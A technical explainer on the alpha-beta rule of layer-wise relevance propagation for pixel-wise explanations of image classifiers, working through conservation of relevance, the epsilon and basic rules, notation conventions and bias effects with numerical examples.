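# The alpha-beta rule in layer-wise relevance propagation and how its parameters change explanations

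## Explaining an image classifier's score pixel by pixel

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given an image and the network's score for a class such as "rooster", LRP divides the score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and several formulas for dividing the score. One of these, the alpha-beta rule, has two parameters that set the weight given to evidence for and against the class. Different settings can produce quite different explanations for the same network and image.

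Explaining a classifier's score pixel by pixel is useful because a classifier can be right for bad reasons. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, mention a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Accuracy figures are a poor way to catch this, and reading a network's parameters is impractical, since VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 138 million of them.

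### The network

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron outputs one number, its activation. In the lowest layer the activations are simply the pixel values. Every later neuron j takes the activation x_i of each neuron i that feeds it, multiplies it by a weight w_ij (a number learned in training), adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias b_j:

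z_ij = x_i · w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

The product z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. This contribution raises the total z_j if positive and lowers it if negative. Neuron j then applies an activation function to z_j, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Image networks typically contain convolutional and max-pooling layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. Neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer detects the same pattern everywhere in the image. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest activation in a small window. The top layer has one neuron per class, which outputs the logit, the score of that class before the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities.

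LRP usually starts from the logit, not the probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give a reason that applies to any additive explanation. Suppose two inputs feed a sigmoid, which maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. If only the first input is on, with value 100, it raises the output from 0.5 to about 1 and gets credit for the whole 0.5. If the second is on too, the output hardly changes, so each gets 0.25, even though the first input has not changed. The first input's contribution to the logit, the score before the sigmoid, is 100 in both cases.

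### What the pixel scores mean

A pixel-wise explanation gives each pixel d a relevance R_d such that the relevances add up, at least approximately, to the score f(x) of the image x:

f(x) ≈ Σ_d R_d

Positive relevance stands for evidence that the class is present, and negative relevance for evidence against it. Samek and colleagues use the example of a classifier that separates urban scenes from everything else. Buildings, cars and pedestrians should have positive relevance, and trees and wild animals negative relevance. A heatmap shows the relevances as an image, usually in red for positive and blue for negative.

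Bach and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that requiring the pixels' relevances to sum to the score is a weak constraint on its own. Suppose two pixels contribute 5 and −3 to a score of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.25 and 0.75. The sum is right, but the second pixel now counts as evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. Assigning 5 and −3 also gives the right sum, and it keeps the signs. Bach and colleagues find the signed version more plausible for many classification problems, but the sum condition alone does not decide between the two. That takes a further criterion, and the rules of LRP differ mainly in which one they use.

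A relevance heatmap shows how much each pixel contributes to the current score, not how the score would change if someone changed a pixel. Sensitivity analysis addresses the second question by taking the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. In a linear classifier, the derivative for pixel i is the weight w_i, which is the same for every image. The relevance is w_i · x_i, so a pixel whose value is zero gets none, however large its weight. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, note that the squared derivatives, a common sensitivity score, add up to the squared length of the gradient (the list of all the derivatives). The squared derivatives therefore divide up the local slope of the function and not its value. For a handwritten digit, a map of them marks the pixels that would make the image more or less of a "3"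 if changed, but does not show what makes it a "3" now.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, make the same distinction: LRP divides the output among the inputs and does not measure how the output would respond to a perturbation. The two can differ greatly in a deep network. Researchers do check heatmaps by altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the change in score, but erasing a pixel with a relevance of 0.3 won't necessarily lower the score by 0.3. Relevance is also not a causal effect in the stricter sense, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split a prediction among its inputs, consider confusing the two a major source of misreadings in high-stakes uses.

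### The backward pass

In a linear classifier, each pixel's contribution to the score can be read directly. In a deep network, a pixel affects the logit only through many intermediate neurons, so LRP traces contributions backward one layer at a time.

Bach and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network of seven neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the inputs, 4, 5 and 6 form a hidden layer, and 7 is the output. The procedure first sets the relevance of neuron 7 to the score, R_7 = f(x). Neuron 7 then splits this relevance into three messages, one for each hidden neuron. A message is an amount of relevance passed backward along a connection. Each hidden neuron receives one message, which is its relevance, and splits it among its own inputs: neuron 4 among 1 and 2, neuron 5 among all three, and neuron 6 among 2 and 3. Input 3 receives messages from 5 and 6, and its relevance is their sum.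 In a real network, the splitting and summing repeat down to the pixels. The procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and Samek and colleagues speak of hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

Write R_(i from j) for the message that neuron i gets from neuron j. The procedure obeys two conditions. A neuron passes on exactly what it holds:

Σ_i R_(i from j) = R_j

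And a neuron holds exactly what it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_(i from j)

Together, the two equations guarantee that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The messages between two neighbouring layers sum to the upper layer's total relevance when grouped by sender, by the first equation, and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver, by the second, so the two totals are equal. The same argument applies to each pair of layers below, so the pixels' relevances sum to f(x). This is the conservation property, and it requires only that both equations hold at each neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri prove it for any feed-forward network, including those whose connections skip layers, and compare the condition to Kirchhoff's law for electric currents, by which as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

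Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP by constraints rather than by an algorithm. Different ways of splitting R_j can satisfy those constraints, so choosing one requires a separate rule.

### The basic rule

The obvious candidate is to let each input take relevance in proportion to what it contributed in the forward computation. This is the basic rule, which the literature also calls LRP-0:

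R_(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Suppose neuron j has no bias, receives contributions of 3, 2 and −1, and has a relevance of 8. The total z_j is 4, so the messages are 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8. The third input lowered the total, so its relevance has the opposite sign. An input with zero activation contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance. If the neuron has a bias, z_j includes it and the bias takes a share b_j / z_j of the relevance, so the pixels' total then matches the score only approximately. The activation function needs no rule because relevance passes through it unchanged. In max-pooling, all the relevance usually goes to the input with the largest activation.

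Bach and colleagues had argued that derivatives at the input are of no use for their purpose, because the slope of a function at a point has no direct relation to its value there. It turns out that in ReLU networks the basic rule is nonetheless very close to a derivative. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this by following relevance through two layers, from neuron k down to j and then to i. For an active ReLU neuron the total z_j equals the activation x_j, so the relevance that i inherits from k by way of j is

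(x_i · w_ij / x_j) · (x_j · w_jk / x_k) · R_k

The x_j in the first denominator cancels against the x_j in the second numerator. The same happens at every intermediate layer, and at the top R_k is the logit x_k, which also cancels. This leaves x_i times a product of weights for each path. Summed over all paths through active neurons, these products of weights equal the derivative of the logit with respect to x_i. Inactive neurons add nothing to the relevance or the gradient, and max-pooling passes both only to the largest input. So under the basic rule, a pixel's relevance is its value times its gradient, a quantity already known as gradient times input.

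This is consistent with the earlier objection, which was to using the gradient alone. Montavon and colleagues explain why multiplying it by the input helps. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the image by a positive factor t scales the score by t, and for such functions the products of input and gradient add up exactly to f(x).

But the equality also means that the basic rule has the same defects as the gradient, which in deep networks tends to vary erratically from one pixel to the next. Samek and colleagues would use the rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance in the rule's maps was negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel. The positive and negative values largely offset each other, and 92% of the logit was assigned to the biases. The values in such a map still add up to the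 score when the biases are included, but a viewer can learn very little from it.

### Small denominators and the epsilon rule

Dividing by the total z_j causes another difficulty, because z_j can be close to zero even when the contributions are large, if positive and negative ones nearly cancel. If the third contribution in the example changes from −1 to −4.9, the total falls from 4 to 0.1. With the neuron's relevance still at 8, the messages become 240, 160 and −392, which still add up to 8. The messages grow without limit as z_j approaches zero, which is the drawback Bach and colleagues identify.

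How bad is this in practice? For ReLU networks that use the basic rule throughout, less bad than it looks, because a neuron with a tiny activation also has a tiny relevance. That is what the cancellation above amounts to, and Shrikumar and colleagues observe that computing gradient times input directly avoids the numerical problem altogether. (With an activation function that is not zero at zero, this protection is absent.)

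A small change to the image can still make the basic rule's messages jump. Suppose the logit rises one for one with the activation of the neuron in the example. The neuron's relevance is then 0.1, and it sends messages of 3, 2 and −4.9. If the third contribution changes from −4.9 to −5.1, the neuron switches off and all three messages drop to zero, although the logit changes by only 0.1. Gibaru and Nyiri derive this jump in general and show that its size depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, not on the size of the change to the image. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, more than ten times as much as under any other rule they tried.

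The epsilon rule is the simplest remedy. It adds a small positive constant ε to the denominator when z_j is positive or zero, and subtracts it when z_j is negative, so that the denominator always stays at least ε away from zero:

R_(i from j) = z_ij / (z_j ± ε) · R_j

The table applies both rules to the example neuron, with a relevance of 8 and ε = 0.1.

| Contributions | Rule | Messages | Sum of messages |
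|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −1 | basic | 6, 4, −2 | 8 |
| 3, 2, −1 | epsilon | 5.85, 3.90, −1.95 | 7.80 |
| 3, 2, −4.9 | basic | 240, 160, −392 | 8 |
| 3, 2, −4.9 | epsilon | 120, 80, −196 | 4 |

The constant ε hardly matters when the contributions mostly agree, but when they nearly cancel and z_j is only as large as ε, half of the neuron's relevance is lost. Without a bias, the messages add up to R_j · z_j / (z_j + ε) for positive z_j, and the rest never reaches the layer below. This loss can be useful. Samek and colleagues report that it makes explanations sparser, since neurons with weak or contradictory inputs drop out, and that the rule works well in the upper layers of image networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a similar benefit from a fairly large ε of 0.1, which damped such neurons and gave a smoother result.

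A larger ε shrinks the messages but also loses more relevance. In the last row of the table, the messages are still far larger than the relevance they divide, so 0.1 is too small for this neuron. Raising ε to 1 would reduce them to about 22, 15 and −36, but the neuron would then pass on only 0.73 of its 8 units, and the neuron in the first row, which doesn't have this problem, would lose a fifth of its relevance too. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. The pixels would then no longer account for the score, which is the purpose of the method. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed an alternative "stabilizing method that does not leak relevance". It keeps positive and negative contributions separate, because adding them together in one denominator causes the problem.

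## The alpha-beta formula and the constraint that alpha minus beta equals one

The alpha-beta rule starts by sorting the contributions to neuron j by sign:

z_ij⁺ = max(z_ij, 0)

z_ij⁻ = min(z_ij, 0)

Positive contributions are excitatory, and negative ones are inhibitory. A contribution of 6 has z⁺ = 6 and z⁻ = 0, and one of −4 has z⁺ = 0 and z⁻ = −4.

The rule then computes shares within each group. An excitatory input has the share z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ of all the excitation, and an inhibitory input has the share z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻ of all the inhibition. Each set of shares adds up to 1. The inhibitory shares are positive numbers as well, since a negative number divided by a negative number is positive, so the shares alone don't show which inputs lowered the activation. The minus sign in front of β restores that information when the rule puts the groups together:

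R_(i from j) = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j

For any one input, at most one of the two terms is nonzero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the formula as the basic rule applied to each group separately, followed by a weighted sum. In Montavon and colleagues' reading, neuron j assigns α R_j to its excitatory inputs and −β R_j, which they call "counter-relevance", to its inhibitory inputs. It then divides each amount within its group in proportion to the contributions.

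### Why the two weights must differ by one

To find out how much relevance neuron j passes on in total, add up its messages. Both sets of shares sum to 1, which leaves

Σ_i R_(i from j) = (α · 1 − β · 1) · R_j = (α − β) · R_j

A neuron that receives both positive and negative contributions passes on a total of (α − β) times its relevance R_j. Conservation requires it to pass on exactly R_j, so α − β must equal 1 whenever R_j is not zero.

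A small departure from the constraint would matter because the error compounds with every layer. If α − β were 0.9 in a network with 16 such layers, the pixels would receive 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the score.

The proof assumes that neither group is empty. If one is, its fraction becomes 0/0 and the neuron needs separate treatment. The proof also leaves out the bias. Bach and colleagues add the bias to the denominator that matches its sign, where it takes a share of the relevance like any other input. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) leaves it out of both denominators, so the inputs receive all the relevance and the sum above is exact.

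Since α must equal 1 + β, only one parameter is free. Montavon and colleagues also require β to be zero or positive. This second condition concerns the signs of the messages and is not needed for conservation, which holds for any β.

### One neuron under three rules

Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 1, no bias, and contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9. The positive contributions sum to 8, and the negative one brings the neuron's total down to 0.1.

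The basic rule divides each contribution by 0.1 and sends messages of 60, 20 and −79. With α = 1 and β = 0, the first two inputs share the relevance in the ratio 6 to 2 and the third gets nothing, so the messages are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first two share twice the neuron's relevance, getting 1.5 and 0.5, and the third gets −1. All three sets of messages add up to 1, but those of the basic rule are up to 79 times as large in magnitude as the relevance they distribute.

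The alpha-beta messages stay small because their denominators, 8 and −7.9, are not close to zero. If the third contribution changes to −7.99, the messages don't change. Unlike the epsilon rule, the alpha-beta rule does this without giving up conservation, as Samek, Binder and colleagues point out.

The formula also limits the size of the messages in general. No share exceeds 1. The excitatory messages total α R_j and the inhibitory ones total −β R_j, so their absolute sizes add up to (1 + 2β) times the size of R_j. For the neuron above, the combined size is 3 with β = 1, compared with 159 under the basic rule. The limit applies to a single neuron, so a factor of 3 can still build up over many layers.

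### Three notations for the same rule

The same rule appears with different signs in different papers. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1. Their experiments used α = 2 and β = −1, so the minus sign that marks inhibition is part of β. Samek, Binder and colleagues adopted the same form and values. The plus form is still in use, for example in the innsight package and in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025).

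The minus form, with α − β = 1, appears in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), in work by Montavon and colleagues, and in *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019). Reversing the sign of β while keeping α the same converts one form to the other.

Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) replace α with 1 + β in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*. The resulting formula, which they call the β-rule, has a single parameter and needs no separate constraint. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a study of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, also describes its settings by β alone. When β is zero, the heatmap contains only positive contributions, and larger values correct for inhibition.

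| Form | Weight on excitatory shares | Weight on inhibitory shares | Constraint | Inhibition ignored | Setting of Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | α | β | α + β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = −1 |
| Minus | α | −β | α − β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
| One parameter | 1 + β | −β | none | β = 0 | β = 1 |

The usual names of the two settings, alpha-1-beta-0 and alpha-2-beta-1, follow the minus form.

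The notations are easy to mix up. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of classifiers for recordings of brain activity, prints the plus form with α = 2 and β = 1. With these weights, which add up to 3, each neuron would pass on three times its relevance, and the input that contributed −7.9 in the example would receive +1 instead of −1. The study used a ready-made setting of iNNvestigate, another software package, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. Someone who programmed the rule from that formula would get quite different heatmaps.

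Bach and colleagues sort the contributions by sign, while Montavon and colleagues sort the weights and write x_i · w_ij⁺ for an excitatory contribution. The two are equivalent after a ReLU layer, because its activations are never negative. They can differ at the pixels, whose values may be negative after normalisation. For example, a pixel value of −1 and a weight of −2 give a contribution of +2, which is excitatory even though the weight is negative.

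### The basic rule as an alpha-beta rule

If the third contribution is changed to −4, the contributions are 6, 2 and −4, which total 4. The basic rule then gives 6/4, 2/4 and −4/4, or 1.5, 0.5 and −1. These are the same messages that alpha-2-beta-1 gives.

The agreement follows from a small rearrangement. For an excitatory input, the fraction in the basic rule can be split into two factors:

z_ij / z_j = (Σ_i z_ij⁺ / z_j) · (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺)

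The second factor is the input's share of the excitation, so the first factor plays the part of α. The same step for an inhibitory input gives β. For neuron j the two weights are

α_j = Σ_i z_ij⁺ / z_j

β_j = −Σ_i z_ij⁻ / z_j

Without a bias, the positive and negative sums add up to z_j, so α_j − β_j = 1 as required. The basic rule is thus an alpha-beta rule whose α varies from neuron to neuron. With contributions of 6, 2 and −4, α_j is 8/4 = 2 and β_j is 1. With −7.9 in place of −4, α_j is 8/0.1 = 80 and β_j is 79.

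Gibaru and Nyiri use this to build a general rule in which every neuron may have its own α and β. The basic rule, the positive-only rule and the usual alpha-beta rule are special cases that set the weights differently.

What does a given α assume about a neuron? Let r be the neuron's inhibition as a fraction of its excitation, which is 4/8 = 0.5 in the latest example. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for α_j by the excitation gives

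α_j = 1 / (1 − r)

A neuron without inhibition has α_j = 1, and α_j grows without limit as the inhibition approaches the excitation. Fixing α at 2 everywhere therefore means treating each neuron as if inhibition had cancelled half of its excitation, while fixing α at 1 means treating it as if there were no inhibition.

| Contributions | Inhibition as a fraction of excitation | α_j of the basic rule | Basic-rule messages | Alpha-2-beta-1 messages |
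|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.76, 0.25, −0.01 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 6, 2, −4 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 6, 2, −7.9 | 0.99 | 80 | 60, 20, −79 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |

The last column is constant, which is both a strength and a weakness of the rule. In the bottom row, the fixed weights prevent the explosion. In the top row, they give −1 to an input that lowered the neuron's total by little more than 1%. The alpha-beta rule preserves the relative sizes of contributions within each group but replaces the relative sizes of the two groups with a constant.

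### The fixed ratio and the argument from ReLU neurons

For a neuron with positive relevance, the negative messages total β R_j in size and the positive ones (1 + β) R_j. Their ratio is therefore the same at every neuron that has both kinds of input:

negative messages / positive messages = β / (1 + β)

The ratio β/α is 0 for alpha-1-beta-0, 1/2 for alpha-2-beta-1, and 2/3 when β = 2. It approaches 1 as β grows but never reaches it, so the negative messages never outweigh the positive ones.

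Bach and colleagues consider this reasonable for ReLU neurons, because "they fire only when their input is positive". An active ReLU neuron received more excitation than inhibition, so its r is below 1, and a rule that keeps the corresponding ratio of messages below 1 at least preserves which of the two is larger. The argument holds for all active ReLU neurons if a positive bias counts as excitation, as it does in Bach and colleagues' formula. Otherwise there are exceptions. For example, contributions of 3 and −4 with a bias of 2 give a total of 1, so the neuron is active even though its inputs inhibited it on balance.

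For other activation functions, the fixed ratio can reverse the signs of the relevance scores. A neuron with a hyperbolic tangent activation, for example, can have a negative output. Suppose its contributions are 2 and −6, and its relevance is 1. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, −4, and gives −0.5 and 1.5, so the positive relevance goes to the input that made the output negative. Alpha-2-beta-1 gives 2 and −1, so the positive relevance goes to the input that pushed the output in the opposite direction.

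Even for ReLU neurons, the argument only shows that the ratio r should be below 1. It gives no reason to prefer 1/2 to 0.1 or 0.9, and the true value of r differs from neuron to neuron. The early papers do not derive 1/2 from the formula either. Samek, Binder and colleagues kept α = 2 and β = −1 for consistency with Bach and colleagues, "without having optimized the parameters". Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommend the setting because it produces sharp heatmaps and works for many networks, which may well be a good reason but is an empirical one.

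Nyiri and Gibaru object to the whole family of modified rules because users have to adjust the parameters, or mix several rules, depending on the dataset. Their alternative multiplies a neuron's relevance by each contribution and divides by the number of inputs. It has no parameter to tune and no denominator near zero, but the pixel relevances then match the score only up to an overall factor. The objection seems fair up to a point, since the constraint α − β = 1 still leaves one parameter to choose, and choosing it takes evidence from outside the derivation.

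### When the neuron's own relevance is negative

When β is above zero, some hidden neurons receive negative relevance, which is redistributed with the same formula. Because R_j is negative, every message has the opposite sign. If the neuron with contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9 has a relevance of −1, alpha-2-beta-1 assigns its inputs −1.5, −0.5 and +1.

This is sensible. In the classifier of urban scenes, a hidden neuron that responds to foliage and lowers the "urban" logit would have negative relevance. Green textures that excite the neuron count as evidence against an urban scene, so they should receive negative relevance too. A concrete wall that inhibits it weakens the case against an urban scene, so it should receive positive relevance. The basic rule reverses signs in the same way. Under alpha-1-beta-0, no neuron receives negative relevance as long as the explained score is positive,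 so the situation doesn't arise.

The reversal also means that the ratio of 1 to 2 between negative and positive messages from a single neuron need not hold for the heatmap. Bach and colleagues use this ratio to explain why their alpha-2-beta-1 heatmaps are mostly positive. But a relevance of 1 becomes positive messages totaling 2 and negative messages totaling 1 in the first step. If these go to different neurons that each have both kinds of input, the next step produces positive messages totaling 5 and negative messages totaling 4. The heatmap can stay mostly positive only if many messages of opposite sign meet at the same neuron and cancel.

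Nam and colleagues regard such cancellation as a flaw. In their toy example, a strongly active neuron excites one neuron in the next layer and provides most of the inhibition to another. It receives a large positive message and a large negative one, so its relevance is near zero. They argue that its relevance should be high because the neuron strongly influences activations in the next layer.

Is that right? If relevance is meant to record the net effect on the score, an input that helps and hurts in equal measure should end up near zero. There is a more serious problem with the example, however, which is that the amount of cancellation depends on β. Suppose the neuron supplies half the excitation of one upper neuron and all the inhibition of another, and both have a relevance of 1. Its relevance is then

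(1 + β) / 2 − β = (1 − β) / 2

This is 0.5 for β = 0, zero for β = 1 and −0.5 for β = 2. The network and the image are the same in all three cases, but the neuron goes from counting as evidence for the class to counting as evidence against it. Conservation does not prevent this, since all three settings satisfy it.

### Why alpha should not be below 1

If α is below 1, the constraint makes β negative. The weight on inhibitory shares, −β, is then positive, so when a neuron counts in favour of the class, the inputs that lowered its activation receive positive relevance from it.

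Bach and colleagues give such a case to illustrate how a bias affects conservation. They set both weights to 1/2 in the plus form, which corresponds to α = 1/2 and β = −1/2 in the minus form. For contributions of 6, 2 and −7.9 and a relevance of 1, the messages are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. They add up to 1, so conservation holds, but the largest share goes to the input that nearly cancelled the other two. Bach and colleagues did not use this setting for their heatmaps.

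The same fault appeared in the linear classifier with contributions of 5 and −3. Dividing that classifier's score by absolute size is an alpha-beta rule with α = 5/8 and β = −3/8. Requiring β to be zero or positive excludes this rule. It also keeps the messages of a neuron with positive relevance in the same order as the contributions, although all inhibitory inputs tie at zero when β = 0.

The basic rule supports the same limit, because its weight α_j = 1 / (1 − r) is at least 1 for every active ReLU neuron without a bias, where r lies between 0 and 1. The weight falls below 1 only when the neuron's total is negative, as in the hyperbolic tangent example, where α_j is −0.5.

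Gibaru and Nyiri nonetheless propose a rule with α between 0 and 1. They set each neuron's α to its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so a strongly active neuron sends most of its relevance to excitatory inputs and a weakly active one sends most of it to inhibitory inputs. They motivate the rule by a loose analogy with Hebb's principle from neuroscience, that connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden activations take both signs, the rule performed best among those they compared in a perturbation test, so the unusual signs do not necessarily make the ranking of pixels worse. But when the explained score is positive, all of the rule's messages are positive, so a pixel with high relevance may have inhibited neurons that supported the class.

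## When the total relevance is preserved and when it is not

The proof that α − β = 1 preserves the total relevance covers only neurons that have both excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Gibaru and Nyiri pointed out in 2026 that work on the rule leaves this assumption implicit, and that the rule does not conserve relevance without it. The literature often presents the constraint as enough by itself. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it enforces conservation between layers, and Nyiri and Gibaru wrote in 2025 that it guarantees conservation.

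If neuron j has no inhibitory inputs, implementations drop the undefined inhibitory term, and the remaining messages add up to α R_j. If the neuron has no excitatory inputs, the messages add up to −β R_j.

| Inputs of neuron j | Total passed on | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Alpha-2-beta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both kinds | (α − β) R_j | R_j | R_j |
| excitatory only | α R_j | R_j | 2 R_j |
| inhibitory only | −β R_j | 0 | −R_j |

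A neuron in the top convolutional layers of VGG-16 has 4,608 inputs, and almost always some are excitatory and some inhibitory. An average-pooling neuron that follows a ReLU layer has only excitatory inputs, because its weights are all positive, so alpha-2-beta-1 without any correction would double the relevance there. The bottom row of the table matters less in ReLU networks, because a hidden neuron with only inhibitory inputs is inactive and has no relevance to pass on, unless a positive bias keeps it active.

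### A small network whose total triples

Gibaru and Nyiri illustrate the failure on a network with two inputs and a bias. The inputs are −2 and 1, and the bias is treated as a third input with the constant value 1. These three contribute 2, 1 and 1 to a hidden neuron, so its activation is 4. The hidden neuron contributes 8 to the output. Input 1 is also connected directly to the output and contributes −2, so the score is 6.

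The output neuron has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, so alpha-2-beta-1 preserves the total relevance there. It sends 12 to the hidden neuron and −6 to input 1. The hidden neuron has no inhibitory input, so it receives 12 but passes on 24.

If a neuron has only positive or only negative contributions, the total can be preserved by ignoring α and β there and dividing all of the neuron's relevance among those contributions. The hidden neuron then passes on 6, 3 and 3.

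| | Directly from the output | From the hidden neuron, unrepaired | Total, unrepaired | From the hidden neuron, repaired | Total, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | −6 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Dividing the unrepaired relevances by three would correct the sum, but it would give 2, 2 and 2 instead of 0, 3 and 3, so the repaired and unrepaired relevances differ in more than scale. The repaired version isn't obviously better, since the basic rule, which needs no repair in this network, also gives 2 to each input. The repair restores the total, but any other advantage needs separate evidence.

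When a neuron has inputs of only one kind, the repaired rule gives the same messages as the basic rule, whose own α_j is 1 when there is no inhibition. The repair is therefore a natural choice, but it makes the messages jump when a small input of the other kind appears. For contributions of 6, 2 and 0 and a relevance of 1, the repaired messages are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the last contribution changes to −0.01, the messages become 1.5, 0.5 and −1 with α = 2 and β = 1.

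### The rule as the solution of an optimisation problem

Gibaru and Nyiri obtain the repair from a more general result. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and start from a reference, which is a number ρ_ij for each connection, computed from the forward pass. Dividing by the total at neuron j turns the reference into shares:

K_ij = ρ_ij / Σ_i ρ_ij

They then consider every flow that starts with the score at the output and conserves relevance at each hidden neuron, and look for the one whose splits are closest to these shares. Their measure of distance is the relative entropy. For two sets of proportions q and k, it is

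Σ_i q_i · log(q_i / k_i)

The distance at a neuron is zero if the proportions are identical and positive otherwise. The full measure adds up these distances over all neurons, giving more weight to neurons that divide more relevance.

Suppose a neuron has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, so that its alpha-2-beta-1 shares are 2 and −1. Gibaru and Nyiri compare only the relative sizes of the shares, 2/3 and 1/3, and separately require the signs to match the reference. Without the sign requirement, messages of 2/3 and 1/3 would count as a perfect match, even though they give the inhibitory input positive relevance.

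If the reference does not sum to zero at any hidden neuron or at the explained output, exactly one conserving flow has a distance of zero. The flow is unique because the output's relevance is the score, and the shares determine how the output divides it. This fixes the relevance of the neurons just below, whose shares fix the next set of messages, and so on down to the pixels.

Each rule corresponds to a choice of reference. Using all the contributions gives the basic rule, and using only the positive ones gives alpha-1-beta-0. Using α times the excitatory share minus β times the inhibitory share gives the general alpha-beta rule.

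The theorem justifies the rule only in a limited sense. The reference for the alpha-beta rule already contains α and β, so the theorem gives no reason to set them to 2 and 1. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful explanation. It does help with neurons that have only excitatory or only inhibitory inputs. Without inhibition, the reference at neuron j sums to α instead of 1. The usual rule uses this reference unchanged, but the theorem first divides it by its sum, which cancels α and gives the repaired rule.

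The tests used two image classifiers with standard weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers with ReLU activations. ConvNeXt-Tiny is newer and more accurate, with about a fifth as many parameters. In the main comparison, the rules explained the logit of the predicted class for 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. On VGG-16, the total relevance of the pixels and biases matched the logit to within one part in a million for both alpha-1-beta-0 and the repaired alpha-2-beta-1.

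### Relevance absorbed by biases

The relevance of the pixels alone did not match the logit, because part of the logit went to the biases. Under the basic rule, a bias receives the share b_j / z_j of its neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a bias can also inject relevance, which happens when b_j and z_j have opposite signs.

For the alpha-beta rule, they write out the total that the inputs receive only for equal weights of 1/2 in the plus form. The same steps work for any setting. With the bias in the denominator that matches its sign, the minus form gives

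Σ_i R_(i from j) = (1 − α · b_j⁺ / (Σ_i z_ij⁺ + b_j⁺) + β · b_j⁻ / (Σ_i z_ij⁻ + b_j⁻)) · R_j

A positive bias absorbs a fraction of R_j equal to α times its share of the excitation. A negative bias gets negative relevance, so the inputs receive more than R_j. The table shows both cases for a neuron with contributions of 6, 2 and −4 and a relevance of 1.

| Bias | Setting | Messages to the inputs | Sum | Relevance of the bias |
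|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | alpha-2-beta-1 | 1.2, 0.4, −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −4 | alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | alpha-2-beta-1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases absorbed 16% of the score on average under alpha-1-beta-0 and 32% under alpha-2-beta-1, leaving 84% and 68% for the pixels. The doubling fits the factor α in the formula, but the exact factor of two may be a coincidence, because negative biases and the mixing of relevance over many layers also affect the result.

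The pixel relevances can be made to sum to the full score by including the bias's share in them. Samek, Binder and colleagues leave the bias out of both denominators, which in effect gives its relevance to the inputs. Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share afterwards. In their example of a linear classifier, they spread the bias equally over all inputs, so even pixels with a value of zero receive relevance. A bias is the same for every image, so these methods assign pixels relevance that does not come from the image. Reporting the bias's share separately seems preferable if the aim is to know how much of the score the image explains.

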